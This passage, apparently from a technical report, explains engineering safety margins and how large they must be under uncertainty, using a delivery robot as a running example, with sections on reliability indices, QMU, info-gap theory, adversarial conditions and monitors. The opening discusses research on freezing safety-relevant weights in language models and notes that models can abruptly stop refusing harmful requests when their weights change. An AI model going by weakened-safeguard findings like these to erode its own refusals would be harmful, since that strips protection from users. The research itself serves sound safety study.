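Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four of these methods find the same weights when given different lists of harmful requests. They gave each method ten lists and divided the number of weights it selected every time by the number it selected at least once. A result of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For most methods and models, the result was between 0.28 and 0.72. One method scored 0.01 on a Mistral model, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce another method's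 published results at all.

Agreement fell further when they removed weights that also mattered for harmless requests, from 0.29 to 0.18 for one method on LLaMA2. Many of the weights these methods select evidently affect harmless requests too, so freezing them could make it harder for the model to learn a new task.

A common set of weights may exist even though agreement across the ten lists is low. If ten selections of equal size score 0.29, the weights common to all of them make up between 29% and 80% of each selection, depending on how much the remaining weights overlap. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically none in common. The methods are therefore finding something real, but which weights they select also depends heavily on the list of requests. Li and colleagues conclude that either no well-defined region exists or current methods cannot reliably find it.

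A developer who uses one list of harmful requests to choose which weights to freeze should therefore test the trained model on other kinds of harmful request. Even if every list picked out the same weights, freezing them would not give a lower bound on the margin, because changes to the other weights could still make the model unsafe.

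## How much margin uncertainty about the real environment requires

Engineers cannot tell from a margin alone whether a system is safe enough to use. The delivery robot's margin of 2.39 standard deviations may be ample in an office where every floor is the same, but too small in a hospital with wet entrances. Engineers also need to know the required margin, r, which must be large enough that the real conditions stay inside the safe region with their chosen level of confidence. The less they know about the real conditions, the larger r has to be.

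### When the error has a known limit

Suppose engineers have an estimate ê of the real conditions e and can guarantee that e lies within a distance u of it. The estimate may itself lie at some distance b from the nominal conditions e₀. By the triangle inequality,

d(e, e₀) ≤ d(e, ê) + d(ê, e₀) ≤ u + b

so the required margin is

r = b + u

Suppose a hospital's floors have an estimated friction of 0.52, one standard deviation below the robot's nominal value, and the sensor delay is as designed. If the hospital can guarantee that the real conditions stay within one standard deviation of this estimate, r is 2. The engineers have proved that the robot's margin is at least 2.2, so it covers these conditions.

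The formula is conservative because it treats both errors as moving conditions directly toward the nearest failure. A supermarket might have a floor friction of 0.68, one standard deviation better than nominal, with conditions that stay within two standard deviations of that estimate. The formula gives r = 3, so the robot's margin seems too small. But measured from the supermarket's estimate, the required margin is only 2 and the robot's margin is 3.22.

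Another reason to use the best estimate of the real conditions as the nominal point is that it never gives a worse answer. Moving the nominal point by b lowers the required margin by exactly b, while the margin itself falls by at most b and may rise. A buyer who has only the manufacturer's figure can compare it with b + u.

A limit on the error holds only if something enforces it, such as a monitor that stops the robot whenever the delay exceeds 0.25 s. The worst value on record is not a limit, because later values can exceed it. If a survey covers 50 randomly chosen floors, the next randomly chosen floor has a 1 in 51 chance of being more slippery than all of them.

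### When the conditions follow a bell curve

Most quantities have no hard limit, so engineers accept a small risk ε and choose r to match it. For a single quantity that follows a bell curve centred on nominal, and is dangerous only when it moves one way, the required margin is

r = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

For a risk of one in a thousand, r is 3.09 standard deviations. If both high and low values are dangerous, the two tails share the permitted risk and r rises to 3.29.

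With several quantities, the required margin depends on where failures can lie. If they lie only beyond a flat boundary, only movement towards that boundary matters, and 3.09 is enough for any number of quantities. If failure may lie in any direction, r has to cover the total distance from nominal. For k independent quantities, each divided by its standard deviation, the square of that distance follows what statisticians call a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. For two quantities, the chance of lying farther out than r is exp(−r²/2), so

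r = √(2 ln(1/ε))

which gives 3.72 for a risk of one in a thousand. For ten quantities the figure is 5.44. If the quantities are correlated, the same figures apply to the Mahalanobis distance.

The required margin grows with the number of uncertain quantities because each one adds an average of 1 to the squared distance from nominal, measured in standard deviations. With ten quantities, the real conditions are typically about three standard deviations from nominal, even though no single quantity is unusual.

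A language model's weights are an extreme case. The random noise that moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights by about 251 has a nearly constant total size, so r is also about 251 for almost any ε. The margin in the worst direction is far smaller, yet the model usually kept refusing harmful requests under this noise. Meeting the any-direction requirement keeps the risk below ε, but a system can have a low risk without meeting it.

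These figures also assume that engineers know the centre and width of the bell curve. If the centre lies a distance b from nominal, adding b to r is enough, as before. The width is harder to allow for, because a small sample can easily make conditions look less variable than they are. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) simulates the design of a hollow cylinder that must withstand a pulling force. The designer sizes the wall after testing a limited number of material samples, treating their average strength and spread as the true values. Too many of the resulting cylinders miss the reliability target, because this "plug-in" method adds no margin for errors in the estimates.

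Statisticians correct for small samples by using a larger multiple of the estimated standard deviation. To be 95% confident that a one-sided margin covers 99.9% of real conditions, engineers need about 5.2 estimated standard deviations with ten measurements and about 3.5 with 100, instead of 3.09. Each measurement of the robot's friction has to come from a different building, since a hundred readings in one corridor are little evidence of how buildings differ.

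### When only the mean and variance are known

Data from ordinary days can give a fair estimate of a standard deviation without showing how often extreme conditions occur. Cantelli's inequality avoids any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The chance that a quantity lies at least t standard deviations above its mean is at most

1 / (1 + t²)

Setting this equal to ε gives r = √(1/ε − 1), or 31.6 for a risk of one in a thousand, which is ten times the bell-curve figure. For the robot, 31.6 standard deviations of extra delay is 1.26 s. To stop within 1.8 m on a nominal floor with that much extra delay, the robot could drive no faster than 1.15 m/s, which is slower than most people walk.

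The mean and variance alone cannot give a better bound, because one distribution reaches this one exactly. In that distribution, the delay is slightly below its mean 999 times in 1,000 and 31.6 standard deviations above it once in 1,000. The freezing sensor described earlier behaves much like this, so the large requirement matters in practice.

When k quantities vary and failure can occur in any direction, the average squared distance from nominal is still k for any distribution. At most a fraction k/r² of conditions can then lie farther than r from nominal, so a margin of √(k/ε) keeps the risk at or below ε. The table compares the margins, in standard deviations, required for a risk of one in a thousand.

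| Number of quantities | Bell curve, one flat boundary | Bell curve, failure in any direction | Only mean and variance known, any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09 | 3.29 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 5.44 | 100 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 12.2 | 316 |

Operators can check how much a risk estimate depends on the bell curve by calculating the risk with and without it. For electricity grids, *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (Anton and Ilić, 2026) takes the gap between each voltage or power flow and its limit, subtracts the expected drift, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the predicted change. If a power line is three standard deviations from its limit by this measure, the bell curve gives a 0.13% chance of an overload, while Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance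 is at most 10%. An operator with a 1% target would need more data on that line. At 12 standard deviations, even Cantelli's bound is below 1%, so the line meets the target whatever the shape of the distribution.

### The reliability index

Structural engineers have used the margin in standard deviations since the 1970s and call it the reliability index, β. *Exact and Invariant Second-Moment Code Format* (Hasofer and Lind, 1974) introduced the version they still use. Engineers first convert the uncertain quantities into independent ones with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The index β is then the shortest distance from the origin to the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, so it equals m when nominal is the mean and m is measured in standard deviations.

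Engineers call the nearest point on that boundary the design point. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this is also the failure point with the greatest probability density (*Limit-behavior of a hybrid evolutionary algorithm for the Hasofer-Lind reliability index problem*, 2023). In these units, conditions closer to nominal are more likely, which Zhang and colleagues needed to assume when they preferred failures close to nominal.

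Cornell's earlier index divides the mean of a performance margin by its standard deviation. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) points out that this amounts to replacing the system with a linear approximation around the mean conditions. The result depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. For the robot, the index is 2.77 if the margin is written as 1.8 m minus the stopping distance, and 2.46 if it is written as the friction available minus the friction needed to stop in time. The robot overshoots under the same conditions either way. Hasofer and Lind's index is 2.39 for both versions, because it depends only on where the boundary lies.

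If the boundary is flat, the probability of failure is exactly

P = Φ(−β)

because only movement at right angles to the boundary matters, and that movement follows a single bell curve. For an almost flat boundary, the formula is a good approximation. Elishakoff and Hasofer (1985), in *On the Accuracy of Hasofer-Lind Reliability Index*, compared it with exact solutions and found it extremely accurate in their test cases. A worked example in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) has an index of 2.74, which gives a failure probability of 0.307%. Ten million random simulations of the same problem gave 0.287%.

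### How much the shape of the boundary matters

When the shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions is unknown, the same margin allows very different risks. Suppose the margin is 3 standard deviations and all quantities follow independent bell curves. If the boundary is a single flat surface, the risk is 0.13%. But a margin of 3 means only that there are no failures inside a ball of that radius around nominal, so everything outside the ball could be unsafe. *Approximation of Failure Probability Using Conditional Sampling* (Giesy, Crespo and Kenny, 2008) therefore uses the probability of lying outside the largest safe ball as an upper bound on the risk. That bound is 1.1% for two quantities and 53% for ten.

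A real system rarely fails everywhere outside the ball, but even slight curvature in the boundary can matter when there are many quantities. Suppose there are 100 quantities and the margin is exactly 3 standard deviations. If the boundary is flat, the risk is 0.13%. Now suppose the boundary curves gently, with a radius of 50 standard deviations. The margin is still exactly 3, but conditions typically lie about ten standard deviations from the design point in the directions along the boundary. At that distance, the curve has moved the boundary by about 10²/(2 × 50), or one standard deviation. If it curves away from nominal, the boundary is about four standard deviations away for most conditions, and the risk falls to about 0.004%. If it curves towards nominal, the distance is about two and the risk rises to about 2.3%.

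Engineers can correct for curvature if they can measure it. Adhikari (2005), in *Asymptotic distribution method for structural reliability analysis in high dimensions*, gives a formula due to Breitung:

P ≈ Φ(−β) · ∏ (1 + βκⱼ)^(−1/2)

Here κⱼ is the curvature of the boundary in each direction along it, counted as positive when the boundary bends away from nominal, and ∏ multiplies the terms for all these directions. The formula becomes exact as β grows, but Adhikari shows that it can fail when there are many quantities. He proposes a corrected index for that case,

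β₁ = (β + Σaⱼ) / √(1 + 2Σaⱼ²)

where each aⱼ is half of κⱼ. For the boundary that bends away with a radius of 50, β₁ is 3.95, close to the four standard deviations of the rough argument.

Corrections at the design point don't help if the boundary has a complicated shape farther away. *Surrogate assisted active subspace and active subspace assisted surrogate* (2021) tests a strongly nonlinear problem with 100 quantities. Random simulation gave a failure probability of about 1.8%, while the flat approximation gave 61% and the version corrected for curvature gave 0.5%. Neither approximation is safe to use on such a problem without a check.

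Both formulas also need the true margin. A search gives only an upper bound on the margin, and using that bound in Φ(−β) understates the risk. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) gives an example in which one component fails 5 standard deviations from nominal and another fails at 4 in a different direction. The paper tries subset simulation, which repeatedly keeps the samples closest to failure and draws new ones around them. With one way of scoring closeness, the samples gather around the failure at 5, and the estimated risk is about 3 in 10 million. The true risk is about 3 in 100,000, a hundred times higher, and comes almost entirely from the failure at 4.

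When the shape is uncertain, engineers can estimate the risk by drawing conditions at random and testing them. Giesy and colleagues use a proven margin to reduce the number of tests, testing only the conditions outside the ball known to be safe. For the robot, whose margin is proven to be at least 2.2, 8.9% of the samples fall outside the ball, so 10,000 random conditions require about 890 tests. With ten quantities and a margin of 3, more than half the samples would still need testing.

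### The robot's risk

The robot's standard deviations describe how floor friction varies between buildings and how average delay varies between robots, so the probability of failure is the share of installations in which the robot cannot stop in time. Suppose the manufacturer allows failure in one installation in a thousand, and friction and delay are independent and normally distributed.

With a margin of 2.39, the flat approximation gives a risk of 0.8%. If the engineers assume nothing about the shape of the boundary, the ball gives an upper bound of 5.7%. Both figures exceed the 0.1% target. To meet it, the robot would need a margin of 3.09 if the boundary is flat, or 3.72 to guarantee the target for any shape.

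The engineers can narrow the range between 0.8% and 5.7% using what they know about stopping. Better grip and a faster sensor never cause an overshoot. The engineers can therefore discount the half of the plane where friction is better than nominal, except where the sensor is very slow, and the half where the sensor is faster than nominal, except where the floor is very slippery. This lowers the upper bound from 5.7% to 2.3%. The robot's boundary also bends slightly towards nominal, so Breitung's formula raises the flat estimate to 0.94%. A direct calculation from the stopping-distance formula gives 0.96%, which means about ten robots in a fleet of 1,000 installations would be unable to stop in time.

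One known failure is enough to show that the robot misses the target, so improving the proof cannot help. The search found that the robot overshoots at a friction of 0.437 and a delay of 0.252 s. It must therefore also overshoot in every installation with both lower friction and a longer delay. These make up 0.2% of installations, twice the permitted share.

All these percentages depend on bell curves that the engineers fitted to records from other buildings. If they trust only the means and standard deviations, the probability of crossing a flat boundary is at most 15%, by Cantelli's inequality. If the boundary's shape is unknown, the probability is at most 35%.

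### Margin over uncertainty

US weapons laboratories assess nuclear warheads using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). They divide the performance margin, M, by U, which is how far the predicted output might vary. A larger ratio gives more confidence that the weapon will work. For the robot, both M and U would be in metres of stopping distance.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed QMU and called it "a sound and valuable framework", according to *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification* (Scovel and Steinwart, 2018). The review also listed "serious and difficult problems", including physical effects that the models represent crudely or omit, too little attention to experiments that check the models, and possible "unknown unknowns". The reviewers also said that combining uncertainties from different sources into one figure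 needed more work. Without a rule for combining them, a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 2 from one team might mean more risk than a ratio of 1.5 from another.

A concentration inequality, which limits how often an output can stray far from its average, offers one such rule. For each uncertain quantity i, let Dᵢ be the largest change in the output that it can cause on its own within its permitted range, wherever the other quantities lie in theirs. Then define

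U = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₖ²)

and let M be the gap between the average output and its limit. If the quantities are independent, McDiarmid's inequality guarantees that

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2(M/U)²)

Setting the right-hand side to ε and solving for the ratio gives the condition that Sun (2022) uses in *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys*:

M/U ≥ √(ln √(1/ε))

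To keep the risk to one in a thousand, M/U must be at least 1.86. If engineers estimate the average output from n runs, they have to subtract an allowance for sampling error from M. With 100 runs, and a further one-in-a-thousand chance that the sampling error exceeds this allowance, the required M/U rises to about 2.04.

This guarantee doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can be very pessimistic. Suppose the robot's friction is always between 0.45 and 0.75, its delay is always between 0.15 and 0.25 s, and its average stopping distance is 1.38 m. M is then 0.42 m. Friction alone can change the stopping distance by up to 0.41 m, and delay alone by up to 0.30 m, so U is 0.51 m and M/U is 0.83. McDiarmid's inequality then guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 25%. But the robot never overshoots in this range, because it stops in 1.77 m even with the lowest friction and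 the longest delay.

The inequality uses only M and the changes Dᵢ, so it must also account for other systems with the same values that could fail. Sun also gives a formula for the best possible bound from that information, and for the robot that bound is 17%. For a system this simple, checking the worst combination is far more useful. When the simulation takes a lot of computation and there are dozens of quantities, finding that combination may be harder than estimating the Dᵢ.

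Independence is a strong assumption. If 100 independent quantities can each change an output by 1 unit, U is 10, but if they all change together, they can move the output by 100 units. Scovel and Steinwart note that other inequalities can handle dependent quantities, but with much more complicated conditions.

The ranges also have to be reliable. Sun studied a steel ball hitting a magnesium plate and treated ten properties of the plate as uncertain. Five of the ranges are 95% confidence intervals from earlier experiments. Such intervals were scarce for the other five properties, so Sun used 10% above and below the estimated value. A bound of one in a thousand means little if the true values are much more likely than that to lie outside the ranges. It is safer to use wider ranges, or to add to the bound the chance that a range is wrong.

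### Fixed targets in buildings and aircraft

Many industries set a target in advance so that engineers don't have to derive a required margin for every project. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) calls the methods behind the reliability index "perhaps the most important results" underlying modern design codes. The European standard for structural design, EN 1990, recommends an index of at least 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which is a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000 by the flat approximation.

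Flight-control engineers commonly require a gain margin of 6 decibels, so the strength of the control system's response can double before the aircraft becomes unstable. They also require a phase margin of 45 degrees, which limits how much delay the control loop can tolerate. Like m, both margins measure how far conditions can move, but neither comes with a probability. An aircraft with good gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase both change a little, just as the robot fails when friction and delay worsen together.

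The US Federal Aviation Administration's target for catastrophic failures is a probability of one in a billion. If the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the boundary of the unsafe region is flat, meeting that target requires a margin of 6.0 standard deviations. With ten quantities and failure possible in any direction, it requires 7.9. Few engineers have enough data to know whether a bell curve still holds that far from its centre, so a measured margin of six standard deviations rarely justifies claiming a one-in-a-billion probability of failure.

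US rules require aircraft structures to withstand 1.5 times the expected loads. How much protection this gives depends on how much the load varies. If the strength is fixed at 1.5 times the mean load and the load's standard deviation is 10% of its mean, the strength is five standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 25%, the strength is only two standard deviations above the mean, and a normally distributed load has about a 2% chance of exceeding it. The rules also require designers to use a cautious estimate of the material's strength, called a basis value, calculated from test samples.

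When del Rosario and colleagues applied these rules to their cylinder, the walls were thicker than necessary for a reliability of 99% but too thin for a target of one failure in ten million. They acknowledge that nobody designed the rules to achieve a particular probability. Still, their result shows why an engineer can't assume that a factor of 1.5 will make a new kind of system as safe as aircraft. Decades of inspections, accident investigations and similar designs support the convention in aviation, and a new delivery robot has no such history.

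### When nobody can defend a distribution

Sometimes engineers have an estimate of the real conditions but no believable limit on its error and no basis for a probability. The first robots in a new kind of building would be in this position. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is a method for choosing between options in such cases. It considers larger and larger errors around the estimate ê and finds how large an error each option q can tolerate:

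h(q) = the largest h such that q meets its requirement whenever d(e, ê) ≤ h

The quantity h is the robustness margin measured from the estimate. The theory ranks options by h without setting a largest possible error in advance.

Which of two systems has the larger margin can depend on the requirement. Suppose a second delivery robot drives faster than the first, at 3.5 m/s, but has a delay of only 0.06 s. At the estimated friction of 0.60, the second robot stops in 1.25 m and the first in 1.36 m. If they must stop within 1.5 m, the second tolerates a drop in friction of 0.116 and the first only 0.090. With the 1.8 m limit, the first tolerates a larger drop than the second, 0.218 compared with 0.207. Ben-Haim therefore advises decision-makers to decide what they need before comparing options, instead of choosing whichever performs best at the estimate.

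Sniedovich objects that info-gap theory tests options only near the estimate of real conditions. Under severe uncertainty, that estimate may be little better than a guess, and the real conditions may be far from it. An option that tolerates small errors in the estimate well could perform badly under almost all other conditions.

For example, suppose the friction could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, with a best guess of 0.60. With standard tyres, the robot is safe down to 0.382 and overshoots on every floor below that. Special tyres make it safe on all floors except those with a friction between 0.44 and 0.46, where they vibrate and lose their grip. Under info-gap theory, the standard tyres are the better choice because they tolerate an error of 0.218, while the special tyres fail at an error of 0.14. But the standard tyres fail over 35% of the possible range and the special ones over only 2.5%.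 If the real friction is 0.25, only the special tyres are safe.

Defenders of info-gap theory reply that the method is not confined to small errors, because h can grow without limit. This does not address the example, because the calculation for each option stops at its first failure and so never examines how the special tyres behave below 0.44.

Their stronger reply is that any alternative needs information the engineers don't have. The comparison of 35% with 2.5% depends on the range from 0.1 to 0.9 and treats every part of it as equally important. If most floors are close to 0.60, the narrow band of vibration could cause more accidents than all the very slippery floors together. An estimate is still information, and people who must decide today may have nothing better. Ben-Haim has also identified conditions under which the option with the larger tolerance is more likely to succeed, even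 though nobody knows how likely.

If two robots fail only when friction drops below some threshold, the robot with the lower threshold is at least as safe on every floor. It therefore has no greater chance of failure under any distribution of floors, even if the estimate is poor. The original robot has this advantage over its rival at the 1.8 m limit, so Sniedovich's objection does not apply there. Neither of the two kinds of tyre is safe on every floor where the other is, so the better choice depends on which floors the robot will meet. Engineers choosing between such options should test both under every condition they cannot rule out, as well as close to the estimate.

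Even if the ranking is correct, the top-ranked robot may not be safe enough. The original robot tolerates a drop in friction of 0.218 and its rival tolerates 0.207, but both can fail if a floor with a friction of 0.30 is possible. To decide whether 0.218 is enough, someone has to choose a limit on the error or a probability, then calculate the required margin from it.

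## What a small margin means for a deployment decision

The margin ratio m/r is a system's margin m divided by the required margin r. The margin covers the uncertainty about the real conditions, at the chosen level of confidence, exactly when this ratio is at least 1.

The delivery robot's margin is too small for its manufacturer's risk target. The manufacturer accepts failure in one installation in a thousand, which requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations if failures could lie in any direction. The proof shows that the robot's margin is at least 2.2, and the nearest known failure shows that it is at most 2.40, so the ratio of actual to required margin is between 0.59 and 0.65. Further testing cannot raise that ratio to 1. The manufacturer has to change the robot, change where it works, or accept more risk.

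### Below 1, about 1 and well above 1

A ratio below 1 means that the margin gives no assurance that the system meets its risk target. A system with a ratio of 0.9 might still meet the target if it fails in only some directions, but whoever wants to deploy it has to show that in another way, such as by calculating the risk directly. For the robot, that calculation gave a risk of 0.96%, almost ten times the target.

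When the ratio is about 1, a small error can change the decision. The hospital that could guarantee its floors' friction to within one standard deviation of an estimate had a required margin, r, of 2. With a proven margin of 2.2, the ratio is 1.1. If the floors are more slippery than the guarantee allows by 0.02 of friction, r rises to 2.25 and the ratio falls to 0.98. When r lies between the lower and upper bounds on the margin, more proof or more searching is worthwhile.

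A modest change in the ratio can change the risk greatly. Suppose the conditions follow a bell curve and the boundary of the safe region is flat, so that a ratio of 1 gives a risk of one in a thousand (0.1%). A ratio of 0.8 then gives 0.67%, nearly seven times as much, and a ratio of 1.2 gives about 0.01%. The calculated risk becomes tiny when the ratio is well above 1, but the extra margin is more reliable as a reserve for wear and mistakes than as evidence of a one-in-a-million risk.

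### Why no margin is small in itself

Suppose a factory wants the same robot to stop from its full speed of 3 m/s within 1.5 m instead of 1.8 m. The stricter limit cuts the margin to 0.83 standard deviations, about a third of its previous value. But the factory has only one floor, which staff clean and measure every day, and its friction stays between 0.58 and 0.62. A monitor halts the robot if the sensor delay exceeds 0.22 s. The worst conditions the robot can meet are therefore 0.56 standard deviations from nominal, and the margin is about 1.5 times that distance. Even in those conditions, the robot stops in 1.45 m.

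A large margin may not protect anyone if it doesn't account for the quantity that changes. At 2.5 m/s, the robot has a margin of 4.30 standard deviations in friction and delay, comfortably above 3.72. But the stopping formula assumes that the brakes can use all the grip the floor offers. If worn brakes can slow the robot by only 2 m/s each second, it needs 2.06 m to stop, even when friction and delay are exactly nominal.

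*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for people who audit AI systems, gives the example of a drone designed for open areas but flown between the buildings of a narrow street. A large margin against wind or camera noise is not evidence that the drone can fly safely near walls. An unmeasured condition can also be a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a test computer is disconnected from the internet. If the engineers assumed the answer and never tested the alternative, the margin they measured does not cover the case in which they are wrong.

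Before deployment, someone has to compare the quantities the margin covers with conditions at the actual site, and write down everything the tests held fixed. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to consider inputs far outside the intended use if they could still occur, and to justify any decision not to detect them.

### Gradual losses and cliffs

The margin tells us where the safe region ends, but not how severe a failure would be beyond it. On a floor with a friction of 0.36, just below its limit of 0.38, the original robot needs 1.87 m to stop. That is only 7 cm too far, but the robot is still moving at 0.72 m/s when it reaches the 1.8 m mark. At a friction of 0.30, it would reach the mark at 1.4 m/s. The impact speed rises steeply as soon as friction drops below the limit, even though the stopping distance grows gradually.

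Katz (2018), in *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space*, studies narrow ranges of conditions in which performance changes abruptly. One of his models describes a spark that heats a small region of flammable gas. The reaction releases heat, which speeds it up, while the heated region spreads out, cools and thins. Nearly all of the gas burns if it starts hot enough, but if it starts too cold, it disperses before much of it burns. The amount burned changes most steeply at a starting temperature of 1.70 in the model's units.

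Near that temperature, the energy released is also most sensitive to every other quantity in the model, such as the reaction rate and the speed of spreading. Katz argues that the same plausibly holds for quantities nobody has identified. If so, a design close to a cliff is most sensitive to unidentified conditions and also has the least margin to absorb them.

Another of Katz's models pulls on a copper rod, which hardens as it stretches but also gets thinner. His formula gives the following results.

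| Pulling force, as a share of the breaking force | Stretch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 12.6% |
| 95% | 16.5% |
| 99% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 26.3%, then the rod breaks |

The last 1% of force adds almost as much stretch as the step from 90% to 95%, so someone watching the stretch gets a warning. Katz points out that a brittle material gives no warning, because its stretch rises linearly with force until it snaps. Engineers need to know which of these their system resembles before relying on a monitor. Some language models suddenly stop refusing requests when their weights change, which is closer to the brittle case if testers only count refusals.

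In the copper model, the stretch becomes infinitely sensitive to force at the breaking point, but the breaking point itself shifts smoothly when the copper's properties change. That helps when measuring a margin, because in this model, at least, the distance to the breaking point changes more smoothly than the performance close to it.

Katz then adds to the gas a tiny random disturbance that grows exponentially after the spark. At a starting temperature of 1.80, slightly above the steepest part of the cliff, the model burns 71% of the fuel without the disturbance. With it, the share burned can vary widely between runs, even though the disturbances start at around a ten-thousandth of their possible final size. One good test near such a cliff is therefore weak evidence, and Katz estimates that it takes perhaps 50 to 100 tests to find the range that covers 95% of outcomes.

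Katz calls these toy models and draws no universal safety factor from them. He writes that the smallest acceptable ratio of performance margin to uncertainty depends on how well people understand the system. He also warns that cutting cost or weight tends to push designs towards cliffs, where performance drops suddenly. A ratio of 1.1 may be tolerable for a well-understood system that degrades slowly, but a poorly understood system with a cliff needs a much higher ratio.

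### When an adversary chooses the direction

A margin requirement stated in standard deviations assumes that nobody chooses the conditions on purpose. A friction of 0.15 is 5.6 standard deviations below the robot's nominal value. If friction follows a bell curve, about one building in 100 million has a floor that slippery, but anyone can make a floor that slippery by pouring liquid soap on it.

When an attacker can change the conditions, r must be the farthest the attacker can push them, with distance measured by the effort each change takes. If soap is the worst threat, the robot must be able to stop at a friction coefficient of 0.15, even if floors are rarely that slippery by accident. At that friction, it needs 2.62 m to stop from 2.5 m/s and 1.76 m from 2 m/s, so only the lower speed passes.

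Tests with random changes can make a system look much safer than it is when someone is trying to fool it. The robustness guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, gives the example of a system that detects false complaints. Its developers replace 5% of the words in each complaint at random and check whether the system's answer changes. This is a reasonable test for odd phrasing, but a person who wants a false complaint to get through would try particular words and keep whichever ones work.

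In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate of compliance for AI systems that covers only naturally occurring disturbances, not attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with errors and faults in one paragraph and with people who exploit vulnerabilities in another. Such a certificate could help show compliance with the paragraph on errors and faults, but it is no evidence that a system can withstand attacks.

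Whether an operator has to plan for an attacker depends partly on who can reach the system. Poretschkin and colleagues single out free online services and equipment in public places. A robot in a locked factory is less exposed than one in a hospital corridor, although factory staff can still reach it.

### Ways to deal with a ratio below 1

The manufacturer could refuse to deploy the robot. That removes the risk of overshooting, but hospital staff would keep pushing trolleys, which also causes accidents. Refusal makes most sense when a known failure rules the system out and no affordable change would help.

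Slowing down has a smaller drawback, which is that every trip takes 20% longer. Reducing the speed from 3 to 2.5 m/s raises the margin from 2.39 to 4.30 standard deviations and the ratio from 0.64 to 1.16. At the lower speed, the nearest failure requires a friction of about 0.27 and a delay of about 0.25 s at the same time.

The margin exceeds the required 3.72 by 0.58, but this surplus may not last. If polish builds up on the floors and lowers their friction by 0.02 a month, or 0.25 standard deviations, the margin falls by up to 0.25 a month. The surplus may then be gone in about 2.3 months, so the manufacturer should retest before then. Measuring the floor's friction again is enough if only the floor has changed, but worn tyres or brakes require new stopping tests.

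A slightly faster robot, running at 2.65 m/s, would also qualify at first, with a margin of 3.78. But the same polish could reduce that margin to the required minimum in about a week, so the manufacturer has to choose a retest interval as well as a speed.

Engineers could keep the original speed of 3 m/s by cutting the sensor delay from 0.20 s to about 0.07 s, which would probably require a new sensor and a faster computer. New parts can change the safe region in unexpected ways, so the engineers would then have to measure the margin again.

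Restricting the conditions lowers r instead of raising m. The manufacturer could keep the speed at 3 m/s but install robots only on floors with measured friction of at least 0.48, and reject any robot with a delay above 0.25 s. In the worst permitted case, the robot stops in 1.71 m. If friction and delay follow the bell curves fitted earlier, these rules exclude about one installation in six. They also need enforcing, because a floor that passes when dry may fail just after someone mops it.

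A monitor can enforce limits while the system runs. The AI Act's introductory text mentions "mechanisms enabling the system to safely interrupt its operation" when it leaves predetermined boundaries. Levy and Perl similarly describe a monitor that detects weather outside the certified range and triggers a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. Poretschkin and colleagues give an example of checking outputs instead. If a camera system estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h, the estimate is implausible and a separate unit should verify it.

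For the robot, the fallback could be to slow to 2 m/s. At that speed, if the delay is nominal, it can stop in time on floors with friction as low as 0.15. But the monitor has to detect the slippery floor before an emergency stop, because once the wheels are sliding the warning is too late. The robot could measure the grip by braking hard at the start of each corridor, when nobody is near. That would take time and wear the tyres, and false alarms would slow deliveries further.

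The fallback has to be safe too. A delivery robot can stop, but a drone that switches off its motors falls. Poretschkin and colleagues require a table that pairs every type of input the developers intend to detect with at least one response, such as handing control to the user. Handing over control works only if the user is paying attention and has time to react.

Deploying in stages lets the manufacturer learn about the real conditions before relying on a smaller margin. For friction alone, the manufacturer needs a margin of about 5.2 estimated standard deviations after measuring floors in ten buildings, and about 3.5 after measuring floors in 100. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.08 in both cases, the friction margin is 5.7 standard deviations at 2 m/s and 4.4 at 2.5 m/s. The robots could start at 2 m/s and speed up to 2.5 m/s once the manufacturer has measured floors in 100 buildings.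 Until then, trips take 50% longer than at 3 m/s.

The floor measurements provide much more information than the lack of accidents does. But even if a hundred randomly chosen installations can all stop in time, that establishes with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of all installations cannot, and the target is 0.1%.

### Margins that change from moment to moment

A robot may be able to take several bad commands in a row safely in an empty corridor, but not even one next to a person. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much error a situation allows for controllers that learn by trial and error. Their safety margin is the number of consecutive random actions a controller can take, starting now, before its expected loss of reward exceeds a tolerance that the user sets.

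Measuring this directly means replaying the same moment many times with different random actions, which is too slow during operation. Grushin and colleagues therefore do this in advance. For 1,000 moments from separate games, they estimate the damage from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions and record a quick signal, such as the gap between the controller's highest and lowest action probabilities on a logarithmic scale. A large gap suggests that the choice of action matters. They use these pairs to build a table that converts the signal into a number of tolerable random actions, chosen so that the loss should stay within the tolerance about 95% of the time.

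In the Atari shooting game Beamrider, 47% of the losses with one of the two controllers tested happened in the 5% of moments with the smallest safety margins. A supervisor who watched only those moments would therefore see nearly half of the losses, over nine times as many as by watching the same number of moments chosen at random. This approach suits a team that has to oversee many machines at once.

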